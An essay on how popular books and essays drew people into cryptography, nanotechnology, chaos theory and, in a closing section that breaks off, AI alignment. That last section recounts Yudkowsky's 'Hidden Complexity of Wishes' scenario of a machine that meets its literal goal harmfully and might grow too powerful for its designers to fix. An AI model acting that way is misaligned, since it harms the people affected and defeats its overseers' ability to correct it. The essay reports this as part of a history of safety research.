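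Diffie telephoned Hellman in the autumn of 1974. They planned to meet for half an hour but were still talking at about eleven that night. Hellman told Plutte that they both enjoyed talking to someone who did not call them crazy. Secrecy had made colleagues even harder to find than reading material, and the two men met only because Konheim happened to know Hellman and Diffie happened to visit Konheim.

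Kahn's book partly served Diffie as a textbook. In the foreword he says that if the Stanford bookstore had stocked a modern textbook, he would probably have learned about the field years earlier. He is guessing about his own past, though, and he also told Furger that he "didn't feel like reading" in those years. In 1979 he and Hellman published *Privacy and Authentication* to help fill the lack of a textbook. It was a tutorial that ended with a guide to the literature, and Diffie described it as the paper he had wanted to study and could not find.

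### Public keys

With ordinary ciphers, the sender and receiver use the same secret key and must first exchange it safely, perhaps by courier. A government department can manage this, but a group of n people in which any two may want to talk privately needs n(n − 1)/2 keys, or 499,500 for a thousand people.

In public-key cryptography each person has a pair of keys, one public and one private. Anybody can look up your public key in a directory and use it to scramble a message to you, but only your private key will unscramble it, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A thousand people need only a thousand pairs, and strangers can write to each other securely without meeting. You can also scramble a document with your private key. Anyone can then check it with your public key, and since only you could have produced it, it serves as a signature.

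Diffie had this idea in May 1975, and it solved both of his old problems. He had been wondering why the government would approve a standard cipher for public use unless it could break it. That led him to imagine a cipher with a trapdoor, a hidden weakness known only to its designer. From there, Hellman says, it was a small step to a system in which each user holds the secret to their own trapdoor. None of this came from Kahn, whose book was published eight years before the standard was proposed.

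James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson secretly developed similar ideas at GCHQ, as Bomgardner describes in *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre. The British announced this only in 1997, and Hellman objected that nobody could verify it. Bomgardner answers much of the objection by quoting an internal NSA memorandum of October 1976 that attributes the key-exchange method to a top-secret paper Williamson wrote in 1974. The GCHQ mathematicians had salaries and colleagues and did not need a popular book, but they did not start a public field because they could not publish.

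Ralph Merkle's work is better evidence of what might have happened in public. As a Berkeley student in the autumn of 1974, he proposed a course project on how two people could agree on a secret key while an opponent listened. For example, one person could send a million puzzles, each of which takes a minute to solve and contains a number and a key. The other person would solve one at random and send back its number, so both would know which key to use. An eavesdropper would see the number but would have to solve about half a million puzzles to find the one with that number, which would take nearly a year.

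The instructor did not understand the proposal, and Merkle dropped the course. The paper that came out of the proposal was rejected several times between 1975 and its publication in 1978, according to Van Oorschot's *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*. By then Merkle had read at least some of Kahn, since he quotes a story from the book about government codebreakers who gave up on a military cipher. But because Merkle was already working on the problem, public research on it would probably have begun within a few years even without Diffie and Hellman.

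### A paper that set a problem

"New Directions in Cryptography" described a practical way for two people to agree on a key over an open line, a method Hellman had found in May 1976. Diffie and Hellman had only suggestions for a full public-key system, and they wrote that "the problem is still largely open". J. S. Joel was "unconvinced" by the techniques, according to a review reproduced on *Some Quotes*, a page about the key exchange.

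Diffie believes that the open problem of building a public-key system drew people into the field. He argues in the foreword that before 1975 anyone could design a cipher that looked unbreakable, and finding the flaw in a complicated design was much harder than inventing it. Researchers therefore had little to compete over. A public-key system looked hard to build, so building one would impress other researchers. The problem gave cryptographers the kind of target that Shannon had given communications engineers and Wiener had failed to give his readers.

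The journal issue reached readers in January 1977. In April Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, all at MIT, produced a working system, now called RSA after their initials. In a toy version, the owner multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes the result, 33, along with the number 3. To send the message 4, a sender works out 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner, who knows the two primes, can calculate a private number, in this case 7. The owner then works out 31⁷ = 27,512,614,111, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, the original message. Anyone who can split 33 into its two primes can also find the 7, so real systems use numbers far too long to split in practice.

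Hellman told Plutte that the RSA paper credits him and Diffie with inventing public-key cryptography. The debt is clear in any case, since the MIT group built the kind of system that "New Directions" described but did not supply. Rivest also had a National Science Foundation grant. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in *Stanford* magazine, reports that the NSA had reviewed the application and let it through, and that, according to a later internal NSA history, its wording was too general for anyone to "spot the threat". Rivest could take up the problem without leaving his post, which made entering the field much easier for him than it had been for Diffie.

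### Seven thousand envelopes

Most people outside the field first heard about RSA from Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* in August 1977, six months before the journal paper appeared. The MIT researchers offered their technical report to anyone who sent them a stamped, addressed envelope. Corrigan-Gibbs, citing Steven Levy's history *Crypto*, reports 7,000 requests.

We know that a couple of the field's founders read Kahn's book, but we can only guess how many comparable scientists read it and did not take up cryptography. For Gardner's column, we know how many readers mailed an envelope to get the technical paper, but Corrigan-Gibbs does not name one who became a cryptographer as a result. If one in 500 had, that would be 14 people, a useful addition to a young field, but the figure could as easily be zero. These readers did at least receive a method they could test and try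 to break, which Kahn could not give Diffie in 1972.

Cryptography also got publicity that summer from sources other than the column. In July J. A. Meyer wrote to the engineering society that published Hellman's papers, warning that publishing on cryptography might break the law on exporting arms. Reporters from *Science* found out that he worked for the NSA, and *The New York Times* covered the story. In October Hellman presented two papers at Cornell on behalf of his students, because Stanford's lawyer feared that a long court case could ruin a young researcher's career. Diffie says the letter gave the subject "lots of unexpected publicity", so anyone who entered the field that year might have done so because of Gardner, the newspapers or "New Directions" itself.

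Robert Kibler, a mathematician at the NSA, wrote in the agency's technical journal in 1979 that the surest hardship ahead was "the growing awareness and education of the world at large". Later that year, when Adleman applied for a grant from the National Science Foundation, the NSA offered to pay for the research instead. Fearing that his work would be classified, Adleman protested, and the foundation eventually funded it.

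Merkle was one of the students who stood beside Hellman at Cornell. He had got in touch after coming across a draft of an earlier paper by Diffie and Hellman in February 1976, and Hellman brought him to Stanford for his doctorate. Merkle later worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where some of Engelbart's people had gone, and eventually left cryptography for nanotechnology.

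## Feynman's lecture, Drexler's Engines of Creation and nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the field Merkle moved to, deals with materials and devices whose parts measure a few nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Writers on its history credit two popular texts with starting it, the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom" and the engineer K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Official accounts usually credit the lecture, but the evidence is stronger that the book changed what people did.

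### An invitation that few accepted

Feynman spoke after dinner on 29 December 1959 at an American Physical Society meeting at Caltech, where he taught. According to Physics Today's *Richard Feynman, the futurists and the nanotechnology initiative* (2010), one listener recalled that the talk's title had puzzled physicists, who feared he meant "there are plenty of lousy jobs in physics". Another remembered that most of the audience thought he was trying to be funny.

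Feynman began with small writing and explained in detail how an electron microscope could shrink text 25,000 times. At that scale, a letter 2.5 millimetres high would measure 100 nanometres. Then he turned to things that physics allows even if nobody knows how to do them, such as making computer parts 10 to 100 atoms across or arranging atoms one by one. He told the audience five times that he did not know how to do something but that no law of physics ruled it out.

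Feynman suggested a method for making tiny machines. Workers who handle radioactive material use mechanical hands that copy the operator's movements. Feynman proposed using such hands to build smaller hands, which would build smaller ones still. If each set were a quarter the size of the last, ten rounds would shrink them by 4¹⁰, or about a million times. A hand 10 centimetres wide would end up about 100 nanometres wide. He also offered $1,000 to anyone who could write a page of a book at 1/25,000 scale.

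Caltech's magazine printed Feynman's talk in February 1960 as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, with the subtitle "An invitation to enter a new field of physics". *Saturday Review* and *Popular Science* ran shorter versions, and by the end of that year many scientists could have read the talk in some form.

Very few papers cited Feynman's lecture in the 1960s and 1970s. *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology* (2008), by the anthropologist Christopher Toumey, reports three citations from the 1960s and four from the 1970s in the Science Citation Index. The lecture did not get ten citations in a single year until 1992. One of the early papers to cite it, from 1969, called speculations like Feynman's "completely vacuous so far as the real world is concerned". Toumey treats his counts as approximate because the index contains errors, including several misspellings of Feynman's name.

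Scientists often don't cite popular reading, so Toumey also wrote to the people behind three breakthroughs. The first was the scanning tunnelling microscope, which Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer built at IBM's Zurich laboratory in the early 1980s. It maps the atoms on a surface by moving a fine needle just above them. The second was a related instrument, the atomic force microscope. The third was an experiment, published in 1990, in which Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer used a tunnelling microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the letters "IBM".

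Rohrer replied that the lecture had influenced the tunnelling microscope "not whatsoever", and that he and Binnig had not heard of it until their instrument was widely accepted. Binnig still had not read it. Calvin Quate had not read it either when he worked on the atomic force microscope. Eigler, by contrast, had read it years before he moved any atoms, probably as a graduate student. He looked it up again within weeks of his success and was struck by how closely it matched his own thoughts, but he said it had not influenced the technical side of his work.

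Documents from the 1980s support these replies, which are recollections by inventors with some reason to play down a predecessor. The patents for the two microscopes do not cite Feynman. In October 1985 the physicist Paul Hansma wrote to him that the lecture had "anticipated" some of his group's earlier research, which suggests that the group had done the work before it knew of the lecture. In July 1986 Conrad Schneiker, who was urging people to use the tunnelling microscope to carry out Feynman's ideas, asked to reprint the lecture, partly because "most people are unfamiliar with it".

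A few scientists did act on the lecture. In 1985 Thomas Newman and Fabian Pease at Stanford wrote the first page of *A Tale of Two Cities* at the required scale and claimed the $1,000. This is the clearest case of the lecture producing an experiment, and the passage that prompted it set an exact target. Michael Roukes, a Caltech physicist, wrote in 2001 that the lecture had "profoundly inspired" his two decades of research. After Toumey published his findings in the Caltech magazine as *Apostolic Succession*, one reader objected that the influence had spread through conversation. Toumey found this credible but practically impossible to verify. When he asked Feynman's son Carl whether the lecture had brought any scientists into nanotechnology, Carl answered, "I don't think so, except for Drexler."

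### Machines that copy themselves

It is doubtful that Feynman's talk drew even Drexler into the field. As a student at MIT, Drexler worked for Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who wanted to build colonies in space. The historian W. Patrick McCray says in *California Dreamin'* (2012) that the talk helped to turn Drexler's attention to molecules in the late 1970s. But Drexler told Toumey that he first saw the talk mentioned in a magazine while looking for references for his own paper, so he must already have had much of the idea.

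In that technical paper, published in 1981, Drexler argued that engineers could design proteins to work as machine parts, then use those machines to build better ones. In *Engines of Creation* he explained the idea to readers with no training in chemistry. The book's central concept is the *assembler*, a programmable device of molecular size that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded as its designer intended. It could build almost anything, including another assembler.

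Self-copying matters because even a small object contains a huge number of atoms. *Will the Real Nanotech Please Stand Up?* (MIT Technology Review, 1999) reports an estimate that building a single computer chip atom by atom with a tunnelling microscope would take 1,000 years. If each assembler could copy itself every hour (an invented figure), one would become about a trillion after 40 hours, since 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion. Drexler thought self-copying assemblers would make goods cheap and manufacturing clean, and might also repair human cells.

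Drexler based his warnings on the same arithmetic. Assemblers that escaped control could keep multiplying and consume the living world as raw material, a disaster he called "grey goo". He saw "basic threats to people and to life on Earth" in both such assemblers and thinking machines. Because he considered the technology inevitable, he wanted society to prepare for it. He also argued that the United States and its allies should pursue the research vigorously, since others might abuse it.

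### Programmers and a chemist

Many of the book's most enthusiastic readers worked with computers. Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, moved to Silicon Valley and set up the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare people for the new technology. According to McCray, John Walker, whose company Autodesk made design software, began supporting Drexler after reading *Engines* and saw a future market in software for designing molecules. Programmers who had made money when their companies went public sent smaller sums. Peterson said such people loved the idea that they "could do with atoms what you can do with bits". Merkle, by then a director of the institute, made a similar point in MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999), and admitted that it would take time to convince many chemists and physicists.

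Donations are weak evidence of recruitment, since a programmer could donate without changing jobs. The best-documented scientist among readers of *Engines of Creation* is Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for the 1985 discovery of a ball-shaped molecule of 60 carbon atoms. In a letter to Drexler, printed in the *Chemical & Engineering News* feature *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003), Smalley wrote that he had first read *Engines* in 1991. He called it "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology".

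Smalley wrote this during a public quarrel with Drexler. He may have been softening his criticism with a compliment, but he had no wish to make Drexler look like a founder. Toumey cites earlier evidence from a 1995 book by the journalist Ed Regis, which reports that Smalley used to call himself "a fan of Eric" and gave Drexler's books to influential people at Rice.

Still, Smalley was already an expert on a molecule less than a nanometre wide. The year he read the book, researchers at the Japanese company NEC discovered carbon nanotubes, which are closely related to his molecule and became one of his main subjects. He would almost certainly have worked at this scale without Drexler. The book probably gave him a larger idea of what the work was for. He spent much of the 1990s promoting nanotechnology as a national effort, and by 1999 he was directing a $33 million centre for it at Rice.

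Drexler's technical paper helped one scientist find a research problem. Biologists could not predict how natural proteins would fold, but Drexler pointed out that a protein designer might not need to, because the designer could choose chains whose folding was easiest to predict. The biochemist Carl Pabo followed this suggestion in some detail in a 1983 article in *Nature*, and later told Toumey that the paper was "a key source of my motivation in first thinking about this problem". Pabo's article, published two years after Drexler's paper, supports his recollection. William DeGrado, another protein designer whom Drexler named as an example of his influence, said he had started before he knew of the paper.

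In the anniversary edition of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler made the much larger claim that the book had "inspired a generation of students to direct their careers toward nanotechnology". Some students surely chose the field after reading it, but nobody seems to have counted them. By the late 1990s, a student could also have heard about nanotechnology from a lecturer with research funding.

### Two projects with one name

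The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for very precise machining. Drexler made it famous, and others then used it for work he had not had in mind. The Foresight Institute's own conferences reflect this change. At the first, in 1989, more than half of the talks dealt with policy, the theory of computation, the effects on society and Drexler's assemblers. At the 1998 meeting, which MIT Technology Review covered, more than 120 of the about 300 participants came from university or government laboratories, and they talked about nanotubes, molecular wires and the motors inside living cells. Drexler gave an angry lunchtime speech against his critics. Smalley said that Drexler's books had had "a tremendous effect on the field" but that he was "now almost a bystander".

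These chemists, physicists and materials scientists used "nanotechnology" to mean making and measuring small structures. They could already point to a working transistor made from one nanotube and to the extremely thin layers of material that had improved computer disks. They expected to make structures in large numbers by *self-assembly*, in which chemists design molecules that arrange themselves without a robot to place them. Mark Reed, who built electronic devices from single molecules at Yale, told MIT Technology Review that there had been "no experimental verification for any of Drexler's ideas".

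Some scientists had avoided the word "nanotechnology". Stan Williams told Toumey that he named his group at Hewlett-Packard "Quantum Science Research" to avoid the word's associations with Drexler, but that the public used it so widely that scientists like him eventually had to adopt it. Drexler largely agreed with this account. He wrote to Toumey that he would never suggest his studies had inspired "the bulk of what is now called 'nanotechnology'". He described this work as older laboratory research that had acquired a new name and some of the excitement about his own proposals.

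### Choosing Feynman

In a speech at Caltech in January 2000, President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large federal research funding programme. He reminded his audience that Feynman had asked there, more than forty years earlier, what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one. A brochure for the programme had already named Feynman among the first to foresee the field. According to McCray, the scientists and officials who put the programme together largely ignored Drexler.

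Any president speaking at Caltech might have mentioned Feynman, but he was also a convenient founder for nanotechnology because he was a Nobel laureate, the public loved him, and he had said nothing about machines consuming the planet. Toumey suggests that the new science needed an authoritative founder quickly. Molecular biologists had similarly chosen Schrödinger, but several founders of their field had read his book before doing their own work. Most of the nanotechnologists Toumey asked had either found Feynman's lecture after doing the work it seemed to predict or never read it. As early as 1992, Senator Al Gore told a hearing that leading researchers "were sort of surprised when they went back and read the speech".

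The reception of Feynman's second lecture on the subject supports Toumey's view. In 1983 Feynman gave a talk called "Infinitesimal Machinery", which he described as the first lecture revisited. He now doubted that building ever smaller hands was "a sensible technique". An engineering journal printed the talk in 1993, and Toumey found only two citations to it in the index. Anyone trying to carry out Feynman's 1959 programme would have wanted to know that he had changed his mind about part of it.

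George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, thought most people in the field had become excited for their own reasons and then "leaned on Feynman" to help justify their interest. Eigler, who felt close to Feynman after rereading the lecture, gave a more personal reason in the Kavli Foundation's *Feynman's Vision*: "We all like to feel close to the gods."

### The argument over fingers

Three months after Clinton's speech, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* about the dangers of self-replicating machines. Smalley feared that nanotechnology would lose public support because of such talk. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. To make the right bond form, he reasoned, an assembler would have to control every atom near the reaction, perhaps a dozen, with a separate finger for each. Because the fingers would also be made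 of atoms, they would be too fat to fit in the space, and the atoms they carried would stick to them.

Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position whole molecules, whose atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, also work without fingers.

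Smalley focused on the comparison with enzymes in the exchange that Baum printed. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, and cannot make steel, silicon or most other materials of modern industry. He challenged Drexler to explain any way of doing equally precise chemistry without water. Drexler answered that he was describing a factory without enzymes, in which conveyors would carry the molecules and computer-controlled arms would press them together. Most unwanted reactions could not start, he argued, because molecules would meet only where the designer wanted. He cited calculations from his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, according to which well-chosen reactions could run about a million times a second almost without error.

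Smalley disagreed. He wrote that pushing two molecules together would certainly make them react, but usually in the wrong way, and that the reactions that would work reliably probably made up "a very, very short list". He ended by describing essays on nanotechnology by Houston schoolchildren. Nearly half of those he read assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

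Drexler was right about the fingers, since Smalley's objection was to a machine that nobody had designed. Smalley's question about chemistry was harder to answer. Drexler had worked out some reactions on paper, and the magazine illustrated one for adding carbon to a surface, but he could not point to an assembler that had carried one out. But Smalley did not prove that only a few reactions could be used, and he was wrong to treat the lack of a working plan as a sign that the idea could not work. Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and the US National Research Council produced one in 2006. In a passage quoted in the encyclopaedia article *K. Eric Drexler*, the reviewers wrote that the speed, error rates and range of reactions of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

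By then laboratories had their grants and did not need the question settled. Drexler may even have helped them get the money. The New Atlantis (2004), which took his side, claimed that the politicians who funded nanotechnology were thinking of his molecular factories rather than products such as stain-proof trousers. It is hard to know what they had in mind, but at least one of them, Gore, had encountered the subject through Drexler. Gore made his remark about Feynman at a hearing where Drexler was testifying, and he was vice-president when the programme began.

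McCray told UC Santa Barbara that people like Drexler are useful partly because they provoke other scientists to push back or to go and see what they can do. Smalley did both. Drexler told Smalley in 2003 that the fundamental concepts of his molecular factories "spring from" Feynman's 1959 talk, which he had come across twenty years later while looking for something to cite.

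## Gleick's Chaos and the citation record

James Gleick, a journalist, published *Chaos: Making a New Science* in 1987, when researchers had been working on chaos in earnest for more than ten years, whereas Drexler's *Engines of Creation* appeared before its readers had a field to join. Gleick's book cannot have recruited the founders of the field, but it might have brought in many later entrants. Because the field was already publishing heavily, the scientific literature should contain evidence of them beyond what appears in memoirs.

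### Why a small error matters

Chaos theory studies systems that follow exact rules, with no element of chance, and still behave unpredictably. They do so because any small error in measuring the starting point grows quickly. Robert May, a population biologist, studied one of the simplest examples in the 1970s. Let x be the number of insects in a habitat as a fraction of the most it can hold, and suppose that the figure for the next year is

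4x(1 − x)

An insect population grows when it is small and crashes when it is crowded. If one population starts at 0.3 and another at 0.3001, they are still close after six years, at 0.321 and 0.314. After twelve years they are at 0.554 and 0.147, and a forecast for one would be useless for the other. While the gap is small, it doubles each year on average, so measuring the insects ten times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about three years.

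With a multiplier of 2.8 instead of 4, the insect population settles at one level. Above 3 it alternates between two levels, and above about 3.45 it cycles through four. The number of levels keeps doubling until chaos begins at about 3.57. In the late 1970s the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum showed that each of these stages is about 4.67 times shorter than the one before, and that the same ratio holds for a whole class of equations. Albert Libchaber and Jean Maurer then saw the same kind of doubling in a laboratory, in a layer of fluid heated from below. Their rough estimate of the ratio, 3.5 give or take 1.5, was consistent with Feigenbaum's.

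### What drew the first researchers

In *Hype! An Exchange of Views* (Verhulst, Krantz and Koblitz, 2014), three mathematicians look back at the excitement over chaos. According to Verhulst, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré had described chaotic motion at the end of the nineteenth century, but few scientists outside mathematics knew this. In 1963 Edward Lorenz found it in a computer model of heated air, and a year later Hénon and Heiles found it in a model of a galaxy. At the time nobody connected the two findings. Physicists took an interest somewhat later.

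Aubin and Dahan Dalmedico (2002), in *Writing the History of Dynamical Systems and Chaos*, date the field's rise to the decade from the mid-1970s and give several reasons why physicists moved into it. One was that Feigenbaum's method came from the study of phase transitions, such as the change from liquid to gas, so physicists trained in that subject could apply it at once. Doyne Farmer, another chaos researcher, told Gleick that the method "employed a whole army of unemployed critical phenomena people". Like the open problem in "New Directions in Cryptography", the method gave newcomers something definite to do.

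The experiments were also cheap, and lasers and laboratory computers had just made them far more precise. Libchaber became interested through Günter Ahlers, a physicist at Bell Laboratories who had already done similar work. In France the state paid for small interdisciplinary projects, and the physicist Pierre-Gilles de Gennes used some of the money to move colleagues into studying fluids. Leo Kadanoff, a leading theorist of phase transitions, recalled being asked why he spent so much time on one artificial model, a criticism he knew was fair. "So I resolve to learn something new," he wrote, and he chose dynamical systems theory, the mathematics behind chaos.

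Popular writing played a part before Gleick. In the 1970s the mathematicians René Thom and Benoit Mandelbrot, and the chemist Ilya Prigogine with Isabelle Stengers, wrote books that mixed new theory with popular explanation and philosophical speculation. In a December 1986 Scientific American article, chaos researchers illustrated chaos with a portrait of Poincaré that a computer had stretched diagonally, as if it were painted on a rubber sheet.

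The researchers came from so many disciplines that they also needed simple explanations for one another. Aubin and Dahan Dalmedico describe how the same few examples and stories, including Lorenz's accidental discovery, kept appearing in conference volumes, early textbooks and magazine articles. Computer pictures let readers see the point of a result without mastering the mathematics. Aubin and Dahan Dalmedico conclude that the media helped form the field as well as publicize it. This fits Hilgartner's view that scientists learn about other fields from popular accounts, though in chaos many of the accounts came from the scientists themselves.

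### A million copies

Gleick told the story through people, above all Lorenz, Feigenbaum and Mandelbrot. He used pictures and anecdotes instead of technical detail and, in Verhulst's opinion, made no serious mathematical mistakes. He also made very large claims, writing that people would remember twentieth-century science for relativity, quantum mechanics and chaos. The English edition sold more than a million copies. The publisher's page for the anniversary edition, Penguin Random House's *Chaos* (2008), lists the book as a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize and the National Book Award.

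Glazier and Gunaratne, who both worked on chaos at the University of Chicago, reviewed Gleick's book for *Physics Today* in February 1988. In *The Fascinating Physics of Everyday Complexity, Beautifully Portrayed*, they found his comparison of chaos with quantum mechanics convincing. They recalled that the early researchers had often worked on unfashionable topics while the mainstream ignored them, and that these scattered groups had begun to see that they shared a problem about ten years before the review. They thought the greatest change was in attitude, because scientists no longer dismissed irregular behaviour as noise. As chaos researchers, they had an interest in saying so, but the review shows that the field had a settled account of its origins within months of the book's appearance.

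In *Chaos*, an article for *Education Week*, Gleick (1989) asked readers to picture two bits of foam side by side at the bottom of a waterfall and to guess how close they had been at the top. The image quickly explains the idea to readers who know no mathematics. But a writer in *New Left Review* complained that Gleick moved far too glibly from mathematics to real events. The insect formula illustrates the complaint. It is certainly chaotic, but no real insects follow it exactly, and weather and disease also affect their numbers. To show that an actual population is chaotic, a biologist has to separate these influences from the effect of the underlying rule, which is much harder than running the formula on a computer.

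Gleick's readers could run the formula at once, because by the late 1980s anyone with a personal computer could produce chaos at home. Schrödinger's readers had no experiment to try when they finished his book. Krantz thinks the spread of personal computers had a great deal to do with the popularity of chaos. The effect of the book is harder to isolate because the computers and the bestseller arrived together.

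### Counting papers and citations

According to Aubin and Dahan Dalmedico, chaos reached its high point at the beginning of the 1990s, a few years after Gleick's book. That timing is as consistent with the book following a boom as with it recruiting scientists. A hypothetical field that published 100 papers in 1984 and grew by 30% a year would publish about 220 in 1987 and 483 in 1990, so its output would more than double after a bestseller that had no effect. Crediting the book would require evidence that growth sped up after 1987, and even then cheap computers might be the cause.

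Counting citations of the book itself avoids this difficulty, but it is not always clear what a citation means. Danette Paul, who studies how scientists write, examined that question for this field in *In Citing Chaos* (2000), and in 2004 published an article on popularisations and the spread of chaos theory. Paul, as quoted by Detweiler, describes citations as both "tools of persuasion" and "a measure of communal acceptance". An economist who learned about chaos from a colleague might therefore cite Gleick only to persuade referees that chaos is a serious subject.

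White (2014), in *Disciplinarity and the Rhetoric of Science*, discusses a 1998 study in which the sociologist Baldi found little support for the view that authors cite mainly to borrow prestige. Baldi thought that citations mostly acknowledge real intellectual debts. White answers that a writer can use a citation to persuade even when the cited author has no special standing. Baldi's result does not settle why authors cite Gleick, since few physicists would gain prestige by citing a journalist.

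White reports that Paul suggested examining citation patterns together with the texts in which they occur. White did this for a 1990 book on the rhetoric of science by listing the other authors cited alongside it in 156 articles. The sociologist Bruno Latour was cited in 67 of them, which helps show what kind of readers the book had. The same method would work for Gleick's *Chaos*. Ecologists who cited Gleick along with May and Feigenbaum had probably gone on to read the technical literature. Those who cited only Gleick on chaos had more likely borrowed a word or an image without moving into the field.

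### What the newspaper strike adds

Phillips's study of the 1978 strike at *The New York Times* remains the best evidence that publicity can change what scientists cite. In the UCSD announcement, Phillips suggested that some researchers learned of a paper from the newspaper before they opened the journal, some saw it in both, and others would otherwise have missed it. The newspaper thus acted as a filter for people with too much to read, and Phillips wondered whether it might lead researchers to give some papers too much weight and others too little.

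The study was small, as *How open science helps researchers succeed* points out, and the strike lasted only three months. With so few papers, chance could have hidden some of the advantage of good selection. A 2003 study also found more citations for papers with media coverage, but it was correlational, so it cannot rule out that journalists picked better papers. *How do the media report cancer research?* looked for a similar effect from the BBC and noted that, without a strike, it was hard to establish how many citations the papers would have received anyway. It compared them with the average for the same journals, which does not solve the problem if the BBC chose the best papers in each.

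The same difficulty is worse for Gleick's book. He wrote about Lorenz and Feigenbaum because their work was important, so later citations of their papers are weak evidence of his influence. Even a perfect strike study of Gleick would show only that his book affected what scientists read and cited, not that it drew them into the field.

Finding scientists who moved into chaos research would require tracking individual authors instead of papers. The relevant scientists would have published nothing on chaos before Gleick's book and several papers on it afterwards. Their number would need to be compared with the number who made the same move in each of the preceding years, and the tracking would need to continue long enough to show who stayed in the field.

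### People attracted by success

Critics of the chaos boom were sure that people were entering the field. The mathematical physicist David Ruelle, who had proposed an influential theory of turbulence with Floris Takens, complained in a 1991 book that fashionable subjects fill up with "swarms of people who are attracted by success", and that the intellectual atmosphere suffers. *Scientific fads and fashions* (2011), a post on the physics blog Condensed Concepts, quotes the passage. Ruelle's complaint resembles Shannon's about the bandwagon in information theory.

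Ruelle's account is useful evidence because he had no wish to celebrate the newcomers. But he gave only an impression, without a count, and he blamed fashion and funding rather than Gleick. His other examples, string theory and high-temperature superconductivity, attracted many researchers without needing a bestseller like *Chaos*. Elsewhere he did list the book, along with the simple ideas and striking vocabulary, among the reasons for the *popular* success of chaos.

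Ruelle (1994), in *Where Can One Hope to Profitably Apply the Ideas of Chaos?*, described work in which someone makes up a model in biology or economics, runs it on a computer and finds Feigenbaum's period doubling. A great many equations behave this way, so finding it reveals little about biology or economics. So many people may have taken up this work because it was an easy first project.

Mathematicians were divided about how much this mattered. John Franks, quoted in the *New Left Review* article, thought that chaos had produced both excessive hype and solid achievement and that even professionals had trouble telling them apart. Koblitz argued that whenever publicity inflates an area of applied mathematics, a lot of poor work gets funded and unqualified people rush in. Krantz scorned the fuss but could not see that it had done any particular harm, though it might have diverted some money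 from better research. Verhulst called the publicity a gift to mathematics. He remembered a great deal of funding for chaos at the end of the century, and by 2014 proposals on it were competing on the same terms as those in number theory.

Newspapers had lost interest by then, but Verhulst notes that chaos theory had become a regular part of university courses on dynamical systems and had its own journals. Aubin and Dahan Dalmedico think that the unified "science of chaos" had dissolved by 2002, while many of its ideas had become commonplace. Students could therefore learn the theory in ordinary courses without joining a movement.

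The publicity also put some people off. In the 1980s many German mathematicians responded to it with cutting remarks. Verhulst thinks they did so partly out of envy and partly because they believed a mathematician should prove theorems "like a monk in his cell". He suggests this may be why Germany has relatively few research groups in dynamical systems.

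## Essays and books that drew people into AI alignment

Chaos researchers already had laboratories and a growing literature when Gleick made them famous. AI alignment had almost none of this in 2006, when Eliezer Yudkowsky began the essays that brought in many of its early entrants. Yudkowsky was a self-taught American writer at a small charity he had helped found, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Apart from MIRI and a philosophy institute at Oxford, hardly anyone paid people to think about the subject.

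People who became worried about advanced AI in those years had to rely on the essays, Yudkowsky's long novel about Harry Potter, and, from 2014, *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The effect of these texts is easier to study than the effect of Schrödinger's or Bush's, because some readers described it online within months, and in 2020 a foundation asked more than 200 people what had influenced them.

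### Essays with a comment section

Yudkowsky published several hundred essays, known as the Sequences, on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, a site he started in 2009. Most are about probability, errors of reasoning, evolution or quantum physics, and only some are about AI. According to the newcomers' guide *My suggestions on beginner steps in AI alignment*, the essays were meant to give future researchers the thinking skills they would need.

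Yudkowsky worried mainly that a machine would pursue the goal its designers gave it, which may not be the goal they had in mind. In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), he imagined a device that brings about any outcome its owner describes. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, so he asks for her to be far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body out. He could add that she must be alive, but she might then come out badly burned, and each new condition would still allow some other bad outcome. Programmers can fix an ordinary program that goes wrong like this, but Yudkowsky argued that a machine able to improve its own design might become too powerful to fix, so its designers would have to get its goals right beforehand.

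Readers who met that conclusion unprepared tended to dismiss it, and Yudkowsky wrote so much about other subjects partly to prepare them. The length must have put many people off. Those who kept going could ask questions in the comment section under every essay and in LessWrong threads where newcomers introduced themselves. Engelbart, by comparison, wrote to Bush nearly seventeen years after reading him.

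### A reader who moved on three times

Nate Soares, one of those newcomers, was a 23-year-old software engineer at Google who had wanted since his teens to save the world by redesigning governments. In his introduction, apparently posted in 2013, he wrote that he had come across Yudkowsky's essays on quantum physics in 2008, read as many as there were and moved on. In 2010 he found the Harry Potter novel, noticed its links to LessWrong and looked around the site, but "nothing came of it." Early in 2012 he came across the physics essays again, felt he had seen them before, and moved on again. Late that year LessWrong kept turning up in his research for a project on clear thinking, and he finally read the essays through.

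The argument about AI then affected him at once. He had taken courses in AI but thought advanced machines were centuries away. He said he hadn't needed convincing, because he had never considered the problem.

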